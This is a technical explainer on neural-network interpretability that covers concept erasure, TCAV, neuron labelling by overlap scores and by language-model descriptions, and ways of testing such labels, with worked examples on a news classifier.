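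The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests. INLP removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing that many at random was nearly as destructive. As a second check, Elazar and colleagues gave the network back the true value of the removed property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

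The same test on the news classifier would remove "mentions money" from the 64 activations, run g on the result, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such a result, because INLP removes only what linear probes can find, and those probes may use features that merely correlate with the concept.

### When removal damages the wrong features

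Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can put weight on other features even when the concept's own features alone would give it 100% accuracy.

For example, suppose a network represents each story by two numbers: m, which is positive for Business stories, and p, which is positive for stories that mention money. Its classifier labels a story Business if m is above zero and ignores p. The stories closest to the money boundary are at (m, p) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A common way to train a linear probe is to place its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. A probe for mentions of money that uses only p leaves a distance of 1, while one that uses m and p equally leaves √2, so training selects the probe that uses both.

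Removing that probe's direction replaces m with (m − p)/2. Take two Business stories with m = 1. One mentions money prominently and has p = 3, so its m becomes −1 and the classifier no longer labels it Business. The other doesn't mention money and has p = −3, so its m becomes 2 and it keeps its label. The classifier's labels didn't depend on money before the removal, but now they do. A researcher using amnesic probing would see accuracy fall and wrongly conclude that the original classifier used the concept.

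Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in real text classifiers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. In the first, it decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was whether the text contains a negation word. In the second, it classified tweets, and the concept was the author's gender or race. They trained each classifier only on texts with a single value of the concept, so nothing in training encouraged it to rely on the concept, and INLP should not have changed its accuracy. But whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the data given to INLP, accuracy eventually fell to chance on the sentence pairs and below 60% on the tweets.

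Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. The researchers tested this on an artificial task where the concept was sentence length, which they could change by editing the text directly. They stopped INLP as soon as accuracy dropped, but changing the length still shifted the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the removal.

The random directions in amnesic probing are a weak control, because a random direction seldom lines up with the task feature as a slanted probe does. Restoring the concept's true value is a better check, since it can reveal that the removal also deleted other information. The most useful precaution is probably to balance the probe's training data so that the concept is equally common in every category. When concept and category were uncorrelated, the sentence-pair classifier didn't fall to chance accuracy. Counterfactual edits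 are an independent check when somebody can write them.

### Erasing a concept in one step

INLP removed 264 directions to erase 12 parts of speech, and such a large removal is bound to take other information with it. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", offers a more economical method. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the average activations are the same for texts with and without the concept. Among all linear edits that achieve this, it finds the one that changes the activations least:

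r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, the edit removes at most one direction. Later layers can sometimes rebuild information removed from an earlier one, so the paper also applies the edit to every layer in turn.

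LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes on the data used to calculate the edit. A non-linear probe or the network's later layers may still detect the concept. LEACE also doesn't separate correlated features. If Business stories mention money more often, the average activations for stories with and without money differ partly because of the category, so making the averages equal removes some of the information the classifier needs to recognise Business.

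He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, with yes-or-no labels, when the task label and the concept are associated, any edit that hides the concept from linear probes both overall and within each task label also removes all linear signal for the task. In one test on chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which often goes with that diagnosis. After LEACE, predictions of the tube across all the images were worse than guesses from the diagnosis alone, but probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

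The experiments used only images, but the proof doesn't depend on where the activations come from, so it also applies to the news classifier. A probe at chance on all stories is poor evidence that erasure succeeded, and the probe should also be tested on Business stories alone. He et al. propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each task label, and on the X-rays it recovered most of the lost task performance. This version seems better suited to finding out whether a classifier uses money in addition to the other signs of Business, though it still needs testing on text.

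Related methods make different trade-offs. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a game between an edit that hides the concept and a linear probe trained to recover it. It describes SPLINCE as erasure that also preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. He and colleagues prove that SPLINCE must leave the concept readable within at least one task label whenever there is an association and a task signal to preserve.

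### From a probe to an explanation: TCAV

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a probe without erasing anything. It takes the probe's weights v as the direction of the concept and asks whether a small step in that direction raises a category's score. Following the account that Bjøru and colleagues give, the sensitivity of category k for text x is

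Sₖ(x) = ∇sₖ(h(x)) · v

where sₖ is the raw score of category k as a function of the activations and ∇ is its slope with respect to each of them. The TCAV score is the share of texts for which this is positive:

TCAVₖ = (number of texts with Sₖ(x) > 0) / (number of texts)

The texts are usually those in category k. If a step towards "mentions money" raises the Business score for 1,520 of the 1,900 Business stories in the test set, the TCAV score is 0.80. This score is closer to an explanation than probe accuracy is, because it connects the concept with the classifier's output. Unlike a counterfactual edit, it doesn't require rewriting any stories.

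The TCAV score uses only the sign of each story's sensitivity, not its size, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every story gets 1.0. The score also depends on the layer. At the last layer of the news classifier, sₖ is linear with slope wₖ for every story, so the sensitivity is the same for all of them and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The researcher has to use an earlier layer to get a score in between.

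The direction also depends on which examples the user chooses. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) describes TCAV as fitting a linear probe to labelled examples that the user supplies to define the concept. If the examples of "mentions money" are reports of company profits and the counterexamples are stories of every kind, v will point largely towards Business. The Business score will then rise along v whether or not the classifier responds to money. The two-number classifier above is an extreme case. It ignores p, but the probe's direction weights m and p equally, so a step along it raises the Business score for every story and the TCAV score is 1.0.

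Drawing examples and counterexamples from the same category should give a direction closer to the concept of money. Repeating the calculation with several sets of examples, and with randomly labelled sets, also helps. At the last layer, a random direction has an even chance of scoring 1.0, so a single high score there is very weak evidence.

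## How does neuron-concept analysis label a neuron?

Neuron-concept analysis gives each neuron its own label, such as "court cases", whereas a probe and a TCAV direction both combine all the activations in a layer.

Researchers search in two directions, which Sajjad and colleagues call concept search and neuron search. Concept search finds the concept that a given neuron responds to. A developer would use it after noticing that the seventeenth neuron has a large weight for Business. Neuron search finds the neurons that respond to a given concept, such as mentions of money if a developer suspects that the classifier relies on them.

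The simplest way to find a neuron's concept is to read the text that activates it. According to Sajjad and colleagues, Kádár and colleagues did this in 2017 by taking the 20 five-word sequences that activated each neuron most and naming their common property by hand. Two years later, Na and colleagues automated the search. They split the sentences that most activated a neuron into words and phrases, built artificial sentences around each one, and labeled the neuron with the words and phrases whose sentences activated it strongly. The artificial sentences were often ungrammatical, so a neuron that responds to repetition could be labeled with a phrase.

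### Overlap scores

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, score how well a neuron matches a concept. They first choose a threshold and say that the neuron fires on a text if its activation is above it. Let M(x) be true if the neuron fires on text x, and C(x) be true if the concept is present. The score, called intersection over union (IoU), is

IoU = (number of texts with both M and C) / (number of texts with M or C or both)

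Suppose a neuron fires on 100 sentences, the concept occurs in 80, and both are true of 60. Then 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 sentences have at least one of the two, and the overlap score is 60/120 = 0.5. The score is lower when the neuron fires on sentences without the concept or fails to fire on sentences with it. A neuron that fired on all 80 sentences with the concept, but also on 920 others, would score only 80/1,000 = 0.08.

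A researcher can put the scores in a table with one row per neuron and one column per concept, then read along a row to find a neuron's best concept or down a column to find a concept's best neurons. Sajjad and colleagues classify the method as neuron search, though Mu and Andreas started with neurons and looked for matching concepts.

Reducing activations to yes or no discards their size. To keep it, Suau and colleagues rank texts by activation and measure how near the top the texts with the concept appear, a method Sajjad and colleagues also cover. Antverg and Belinkov use a neuron's average activation on texts that have the concept.

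### Labels made from several concepts

A single concept is often too simple to describe what a neuron responds to. In an image classifier that Mu and Andreas studied, the best one-word label for one neuron was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. When they allowed ten concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT, the label became a list of sports grounds that excluded football fields, and the overlap rose to 0.17. The neuron evidently responds to sports grounds in general.

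There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses a beam search. It starts with single concepts, keeps the ten with the highest overlap, extends each with every other concept, and again keeps the best ten. The search can miss the best formula if that formula's parts score poorly by themselves. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) breaks the overlap score into parts that let a program rule out whole groups of formulas, so its search is guaranteed to find the best one. That search matches neurons with the locations of concepts in images, so text would need its own version.

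Mu and Andreas also labelled neurons in a text classifier, a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They studied the 1,024 neurons of the last hidden layer on 10,000 sentence pairs. Their concepts were the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, each recorded separately for the two sentences, plus four levels of word overlap between the sentences. They counted a neuron as firing if its activation was above zero, and kept only neurons that fired on at least 500 pairs.

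| Neuron | Formula, in words | Overlap | Weight for "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | "man" only in the first sentence, or "eating" in the second, with no "woman" in the first; or "dancing" in the second | 0.123 | +0.040 |
| 15 | "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits" in the second, and no "sits" in the first | 0.239 | +0.086 |
| 99 | over 75% of words shared, no adjective in the second, no "people" in the first; or "basket" or "tv" in the first | 0.118 | −0.021 |
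| 473 | a common noun in the first; no "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" in the second | 0.586 | −0.050 |

The first three formulas describe shortcuts. If the first sentence mentions a man and the second doesn't, the pair is often a contradiction in the training data, and neuron 870 makes the network more likely to predict contradiction.

Neuron 473 has by far the highest overlap, yet Mu and Andreas call its role unclear. Its formula is probably true of most pairs, because nearly every first sentence contains a noun. A label true of every text gets an overlap equal to the share of texts on which the neuron fires, so a neuron that fires on 60% of texts would score 0.6 with the label "is a text". An overlap therefore means little until researchers compare it with that share.

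A high overlap doesn't mean that a neuron helps the model predict accurately, either. In the sentence-pair network, the higher a neuron's overlap, the less accurate predictions tended to be when it fired (a correlation of −0.60). In the image classifier, they tended to be more accurate (+0.31). Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the concepts available as labels. The image concepts were objects and scenes relevant to the task, while a neuron that a few words can describe is unlikely to carry out the reasoning that the sentence task requires.

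Formulas also get harder to read as they grow. The average overlap for the image classifier rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, then levelled off. For the sentence-pair classifier, it was still rising past thirty concepts, but few people could understand a formula that long. With over 4,000 concepts to combine, some of the overlap may also be due to chance.

### What a threshold leaves out

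The threshold determines which part of a neuron's behaviour the label describes. For the image classifier, Mu and Andreas counted only the highest 0.5% of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) argue in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that such labels are incomplete because they ignore lower activations. Their method divides a neuron's activations into clusters and searches for a formula for each.

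*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that single neurons in several language models respond to more than one concept, and that the activations for each concept form a roughly bell-shaped distribution around a different level. A neuron might have activations around 8 for court cases and around 3 for tennis matches. With the threshold at 6, its label would be "court cases", and a reader would not expect the neuron to affect how a text classifier labels a report on a tennis match.

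### Ranking neurons by a probe's weights

An overlap score considers each neuron by itself, so it can't find a group of neurons that carry a concept together. A linear probe can, because it gives every neuron a weight. To turn a probe into a neuron search, the researcher ranks the neurons by the size of their weights, usually after adding a penalty that keeps the weights small:

loss + λ₁ Σ |vᵢ| + λ₂ Σ vᵢ²

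Here vᵢ is the weight of neuron i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strengths of the L1 and L2 penalties. The L1 penalty alone makes the probe sparse, meaning that most weights are exactly zero, while the L2 penalty alone spreads weight across neurons that vary together. The elastic net uses both.

The choice of penalty can greatly change the ranking. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1.0 and neuron B one of 0.9 whenever a story mentions money, and both are zero otherwise. The probe needs a combined contribution of 2 to detect the concept. Under L1, using A alone gives a penalty of 2.00 and using B alone gives 2.22, so A gets a weight of 2 and B gets zero, even though B carries the same information. Under L2, using A alone gives a penalty of 4.00, but weights of 1.10 for A and 0.99 for B give only 2.21, so the two neurons rank almost equally.

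It also favours B if somebody multiplies all of B's activations by ten, because a much smaller weight then has the same effect. Sajjad and colleagues recommend rescaling every neuron to the same average and spread before training the probe. Some researchers fit a bell curve to the activations instead of training a linear probe, but a bell curve fits poorly in a layer whose neurons are often exactly zero.

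In a well-known result of sparse probing, Radford and colleagues found a "sentiment neuron" in a language network and claimed that it was enough to predict whether a review was favourable. *interpretability and feature representations* re-examined that neuron and found that leaving it out barely hurt a sentiment classifier and sometimes helped. It also found that 100 random neurons from the same network were better features than the sentiment neuron alone. So a neuron can rank highest for a concept even when the rest of the layer predicts that concept just as well.

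### Labels for a news classifier's 64 neurons

Das and colleagues applied concept search to the AG News classifier whose last hidden layer has 64 neurons. They trained three networks without much tuning and chose the LSTM, which labelled 90% of the test articles correctly. Then they ran the 7,600 test articles through it and recorded each neuron's activation on each article.

The analysis used each neuron's highest activation to define two sets of articles. The positive set held articles at 80% of that maximum or more, and the negative set held articles at 20% or less. If the maximum was 10, an article with an activation of 8.5 was positive, one with 1.5 was negative, and one with 5 belonged to neither. Both boundaries depend on the one article with the highest activation. If an outlier had reached 20, the positive set would have started at 16 and might have contained only that article.

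Next they looked for words typical of the positive set, using TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in a text but rare in the collection. They dropped words that were also common in the negative set. They looked up the rest in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the meanings under broader ones, and used each word's most common noun sense as a concept. Eleven neurons got no label because they never activated or because none of their words led to a WordNet noun, which left 53 with labels.

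*Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a tutorial by Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues that covers the same study, lists all 53 labels. Many seem to pair a word with its broader term, as in "company, institution", so they contain fewer distinct concepts than words. Some labels also rely on WordNet senses that don't fit the news. Four neurons have "lipid" next to "oil" in their labels, and three have "stocks, framework", presumably because the program used the sense of "stocks" that means a wooden frame. Someone who knows the dataset can guess that these neurons respond to market reports, but the labels alone would be misleading.

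To test the labels, Das and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 target sentences for each neuron that had to contain its concepts and 20 other sentences that had to avoid them. They used half of each group in a first round. A label counted as confirmed if at least eight of the ten target sentences raised the neuron's activation above 80% of its maximum. They report in the text that 31 neurons passed, though their full table lists 32. In a second round with the remaining sentences, 25 passed again. They then tested whether the target sentences activated these 25 neurons more than the other sentences did, and the p-value was below 0.05 for 23 of them.

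### Concepts or categories?

Das and colleagues conclude that specific concepts activate the neurons and so influence the network's output. This result looks less impressive when the 25 labels are sorted by the news category each one suggests.

| Category | Typical label | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| World | Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad | 7 |
| Sports | activity, time period, league | 7 |
| Sci/Tech | software, code, internet | 8 |
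| Business | company, institution | 3 |

All seven World neurons have the same three place names, in varying order. The sample articles in the paper date from around 2004, when the war in Iraq dominated the World section. A neuron that responded to every kind of World story would therefore still have "Iraq" and "Baghdad" as its most typical words, and sentences about car bombs in Baghdad would still activate it.

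The comparison sentences couldn't reveal this, because none of the four that the tutorial prints is from the category of the neuron it tests. The two for an Iraq neuron are about a weather algorithm and a drug trial, and the two for a software neuron are about a retailer's earnings and a diplomatic meeting. To tell "Iraq" from "World", the test would need World stories that don't mention the Middle East, such as an election in Brazil, and stories from other categories that do, such as a company winning a contract in Baghdad. The probe for mentions of money had the same problem, since it could score 85% by recognising Business.

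The claim about the output has even less support, because Das and colleagues didn't ablate any neuron or measure any change in the classifier's labels. They also didn't report the neurons' weights for the four categories, whereas Mu and Andreas did report such weights for their own neurons. In a layer this close to the output, those weights would be easy to obtain and would give evidence of which category each neuron makes more likely.

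### Recalculating the tests

The following calculations aren't in the paper but use only its published figures. With 25 tests, about one neuron in twenty would reach p < 0.05 by chance if none of the labels had any effect. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/25 = 0.002. Twenty-two neurons still pass. The other three, neurons 38, 52 and 62, all have the label "company, institution", so no Business neuron passes, but the remaining results look very strong.

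They look too strong for the percentages printed beside them. Das and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every target sentence with every other sentence. U is the number of pairs in which the target sentence has the lower activation. With ten sentences of each kind there are 100 pairs, and

z = (U − 50) / √(10 × 10 × 21 / 12) = (U − 50) / 13.23

Twenty of the 25 neurons have a z-score of −3.7796, which corresponds to U = 0, the lowest possible value. Each of the ten target sentences must therefore have scored higher than all ten others. The weaker results fit the same formula. For example, neuron 38's z-score of −2.0410 corresponds to U = 23, and the standard small-sample adjustment then gives exactly the published p-value of 0.0452.

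Neuron 55, labeled "software, code, internet", is one of the twenty. In the same table, 90% of its target sentences and 20% of the others scored above the threshold. One target sentence therefore scored below the threshold and two of the others scored above it, so those two outscored that target sentence. This means U must be at least 2, and the z-score can't be lower than −3.63.

If t target sentences are below the threshold and n other sentences are above it, U is at least t × n. Of the twenty neurons with U = 0, fifteen break this rule. The other five satisfy it only because all their target sentences were above the threshold. Neuron 60 also breaks the rule, since its percentages require U to be at least 4 but its z-score corresponds to U = 2. So 16 of the 25 rows are impossible, if the percentages and the test used the same sentences and both percentages used the same threshold.

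One of those conditions has probably failed. The argument works for any threshold that both percentages share, but the rows are possible if the target column counts activations above 80% of the maximum and the other column counts those above a lower level. The two columns may also come from different sentences than the z-scores.

The tutorial adds to the doubt by defining the non-target percentage in two ways. Its list of terms defines the percentage as the share of non-target inputs that activate the neuron, but its instructions define it as the share of target inputs that activate any other neuron. The second definition would remove the conflict with the z-scores, but it is hard to reconcile with the low values in the table. Seven neurons share the Iraq label, so a sentence about Baghdad that activates one should usually activate another. Under the second definition, the percentage for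 those neurons should therefore be far above 10 or 20%.

Das and colleagues link to a public repository of code and result files. The activations for the individual sentences would show which explanation is right, but until somebody checks them, it is safer to rely on the percentages alone. Fisher's exact test, which uses only the numbers of sentences above and below the threshold, gives p-values under 0.05 for 21 neurons and under the corrected limit of 0.002 for 11. The test is weaker because it ignores how far above the threshold a sentence is, but it still indicates that many of the neurons respond more to their target sentences. The more serious problem is that the target sentences differ from the others in category as well as in concept.

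### Concept induction with two million classes

The news study adapts a method that Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) applied to images in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*. Their network sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchen, street and skyscraper. The layer again had 64 neurons, and the boundaries of the two sets were again 80% and 20% of the maximum. The labels came from concept induction, a form of logical search. The program receives a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples and background knowledge. It looks for a description that, according to the background knowledge, is true of everything in P and nothing in N. If a neuron activates for cars, trucks and motorcycles but not for bicycles, the program might return "motor vehicle", even if nobody used that term for any of the images.

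The background knowledge was a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. People had already listed the objects in each photograph, and the program matched those objects to classes with the same name. Since a perfect description seldom exists, it ranks candidates by coverage:

coverage(E) = (positives that fit E + negatives that don't fit E) / (all examples)

This score can be very high for a useless label. With 10 positive and 990 negative images, a description that fits no image has a coverage of 990/1,000 = 0.99. Most labels in the study scored above 0.98, including "fire hydrant" for neuron 20. When Dalal, Rayan and colleagues searched Google Images for fire hydrants, fewer than 6% of the pictures activated that neuron. The label "crosswalk" for neuron 1 had about the same coverage, but 89% of new crosswalk pictures activated the neuron, compared with 29% of pictures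 for other labels.

The researchers confirmed the labels of 20 neurons by the same 80% rule as in the news study. In a test on further images, 19 of the 20 had p-values below 0.05. They also gave GPT-4 the object lists for the positive and negative images and asked what set the positive ones apart. GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for 27 neurons, and people in a separate study found its concepts easier to understand. But about 22 of those 27 labels, such as "Bathroom", "Living Room" and "Street Scene", name one of the network's ten categories. Concept induction mostly produced names of objects, such as "night table" and "central reservation". A broad label that repeats a category passes this kind of test more easily but is less informative to a developer.

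The news study kept the two sets and the 80% rule, but it used word counts and WordNet instead of searching for a logical description that fits the positive articles and excludes the negative ones. The photographs came with lists of their objects, but the news articles have no lists of their concepts, so somebody would have to label them before a logical search could be run. The change lost the main benefit of a hierarchy, which is finding what several different words have in common.

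The image tables may also help explain the impossible rows in the news table. In one image table, 72.3% of the non-target images activate neuron 0, "building", above 80% of its maximum. In another, the same 72.3% is the share that activate it above zero, and only 2.3% exceed 60% of the maximum. The first table's heading must therefore be wrong. A similar error in only the non-target column of the news table would explain its impossible rows.

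### Descriptions written by language models

All these methods choose labels from a list, whether it has 4,000 entries or two million. A language model can instead write a description without a list. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) trace this approach to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 labelled all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL.

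The procedure resembles what Kádár and colleagues did by hand. A program runs a large collection of text through the network and saves the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. It gives these passages to GPT-4, with each token's activation rounded on a scale from 0 to 10, and asks for a short description of what the neuron responds to, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". On Bills and colleagues' test of these descriptions, only about 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

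Later projects mostly used the same method with different components. Choi and colleagues (2024) used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to describe neurons in Llama-3.1 8B, with passages from chat logs and web pages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) studied three networks and also checked whether a description predicts the effect of changing the neuron. Researchers now describe the features of sparse autoencoders in the same way.

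Feldhus and Kopf point out that a description can't go beyond the concepts in the collection of passages it came from. A World neuron described from 2004 news will look like a neuron for Iraq, but the same neuron might look like one for elections if the classifier is run on news from another decade. They also warn that descriptions tend to be too broad, and that a different prompt or language model can produce a different description of the same neuron.

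A more basic weakness is that the usual method gives the model only the strongest activations. It includes no examples where the neuron is inactive or moderately active, an omission that La Rosa and colleagues also criticise in overlap labels. For a text classifier, it would be sensible to include articles from the same category with low activations. If the model is given ten World stories about Iraq that activate a neuron and ten about other countries that don't, "world news" is no longer an adequate description.

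*NeuronScope* (2026) addresses another limit of the recipe, which usually gives each neuron only one description. It uses several language-model agents that work together to split a neuron's behaviour into components and describe each one. The agents then revise the descriptions over several rounds, using the neuron's activations as feedback. On three open-weight language models, the revised descriptions matched the activations better than descriptions written in a single pass. For a neuron that responds to both court cases and tennis matches, this should produce two short descriptions instead of one vague phrase such as "courts and competitions".

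## How can a neuron's label be tested?

A label such as "court cases" is a hypothesis about a neuron, usually based on a few texts that activated it strongly. Researchers test the label by predicting activations from it alone, running new texts with and without the concept, or changing the neuron and measuring the effect on the network's output.

### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tested their labels by simulation. They gave GPT-4 a neuron's label and a text, and had it estimate the neuron's activation on each token from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations:

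score = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(eᵢ − ē) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (eᵢ − ē)² ]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, eᵢ is the estimate, and ā and ē are their averages. Suppose a neuron's activations on "The court fined the bank" are 0, 8, 4, 0 and 0. A simulator given the label "court cases" might estimate 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which scores 0.875, while one given the label "banks" might estimate 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which scores −0.375.

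Few of the labels for GPT-2 XL scored well. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, and that most of these were "not very interesting".

Choi and colleagues got much higher scores on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, they generated 25 descriptions and kept the one with the best simulation score. For one neuron, the description "tokens with specific capitalized letters" scored 0.28, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. On 100 random neurons, the chosen descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's descriptions.

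Those scores came from a simulator that Choi and colleagues trained for this task. When they scored the same descriptions with a larger model that they only prompted, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. A simulation score therefore depends on the simulator as well as the label, and scores from different projects aren't comparable. This also applies to the averages in *NeuronScope*, which range from 0.39 to 0.66 for layers of three open-weight models. Its repeated revisions added about 0.05 to 0.10, but some increase was to be expected because the method selected descriptions by simulation score.

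### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

An input test compares the texts that have the concept with the texts on which the neuron fires. In an example with invented counts, a neuron in the news classifier fires on 200 of the 7,600 test articles, and a researcher considers three labels for it.

| Label | Articles with the concept | Neuron fires on | Precision | Recall | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
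| murder trials | 50 | 48 of them | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| court cases | 210 | 180 of them | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| law and politics | 2,000 | 200 of them | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Precision is the share of articles with the concept that also make the neuron fire. Recall is the share of articles making the neuron fire that also have the concept. The label "murder trials" is too narrow, so it has high precision and low recall. The label "law and politics" is too broad, so it has low precision and high recall.

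Now suppose the researcher reads only the 20 articles with the highest activations, and all 20 are court cases. The labels "court cases" and "law and politics" both fit all 20. The test measures recall on the strongest activations, so it misses the 1,800 articles about law and politics on which the neuron doesn't fire.

Testing the label on new texts written from it has the opposite weakness. If GPT-4 writes sentences about murder trials, the neuron will fire on nearly all of them, and the label will look excellent even though it misses three quarters of the articles that make the neuron fire. The target sentences Das and colleagues used for their news classifier have this limitation.

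In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured precision and recall for 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL labels that had scored at least 0.8. For precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. For recall, they searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence with "Wednesday" but not in one with "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

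These were supposed to be the best labels in the collection. Huang and colleagues explain the conflict with an example. Take a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Its precision is 0.50 if half the test texts contain each year. But the simulation score came from five texts with top activations and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is

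1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

so the mistake will almost never affect the score.

Their test is strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. Bills and colleagues had described the strongest activations, so some of the missing recall probably comes from weak ones. Some labels are also ambiguous. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", and precision can't be calculated until somebody decides, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta.

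### Sanity checks for the metrics

A metric should give a worse score when someone damages a correct label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 metrics for this with two tests. Both tests alter the yes-or-no record of which inputs have the concept. The missing-labels test changes about half of the "yes" entries to "no" at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes random "no" entries to "yes" until the number of "yes" entries has about doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad.

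A metric counted as detecting the damage to a neuron's label if its score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, it had to detect the damage for over 90% of neurons in both tests, on real networks and on simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly. The table shows some results for real vision and language networks.

| Metric | Noticed missing labels | Noticed extra labels | Verdict |
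|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |
| Difference in mean activation, with and without the concept | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
| Correlation, half the inputs top-activating | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Overlap (IoU) | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |

Three other metrics passed: the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

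Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a neuron fires on ten of the 7,600 news articles and the label is perfect, removing five of the ten "yes" entries lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.93%, because the label is still right about all the articles without the concept. But the overlap falls from 1 to 0.5. On simulated neurons that fired on over 10% of inputs, every metric except recall detected extra labels.

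Correlation passes on an ordinary sample but fails on one with many top-activating inputs, which is the kind used to compute the simulation scores. Choi and colleagues used 20 top texts and five random ones per neuron. They included the random texts to penalise broad descriptions, but a random text is seldom closely related to a label without matching it. For "court cases", the informative examples are articles about a new law or an arrest that don't mention a court.

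Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose concepts they already knew and measured how consistently each metric ranked the right label above wrong ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for both overlap and F1 and 0.67 for recall. Correlation uses the size of the activations, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

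Fuzzing, which Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page describes, also avoids relying on top activations. A language model reads a text with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the label predicts activation on them. The activating texts cover different levels of the neuron's activation, and the other texts have random tokens highlighted.

### Testing a label against the output

A label can correctly describe the inputs that activate a neuron without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The label "full stops" would fit whether the neuron signals that the next word needs a capital letter or helps count sentences.

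To test whether neurons affect the output, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another. One task was to complete "The capital of Canada is". For example, if some neurons encode the location, replacing their activations with those from "The capital of France is" should change the answer from Ottawa to Paris. The researchers chose the neurons by their labels, by how well their activations matched the concept, or at random.

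Changing neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as changing random ones on most tasks, and only somewhat more for labels about numbers. Changing neurons chosen by their activations had a much larger effect. So the concepts affected the output through these layers, but the labels were a poor guide to which neurons to change. Even the successful changes involved hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron was enough.

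This is strong evidence against using such labels to edit a model. It is weaker evidence against the labels as descriptions, since "locations" describes only which texts activate the neuron. Explaining a classifier's decisions also requires knowing how the neuron affects the output, which researchers seldom test. Of the 19 studies in Feldhus and Kopf's table of evaluation methods, ten measured simulation scores and three tested effects on the output.

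### Neurons that respond to several concepts

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, so a label that names only one of them is too narrow. Suppose a neuron fires on 180 of 200 stories about court cases and 120 of 150 about tennis, and on nothing else. The label "court cases" has a precision of 0.90 but a recall of 0.60. Adding "tennis matches" as a second description raises recall to 1.00 and lowers precision slightly, to 300/350 = 0.86.

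*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that writes several descriptions for each neuron. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, the descriptions covered quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. The method also measures how different a neuron's descriptions are, which helps distinguish neurons with several concepts from neurons with one concept described in several ways.

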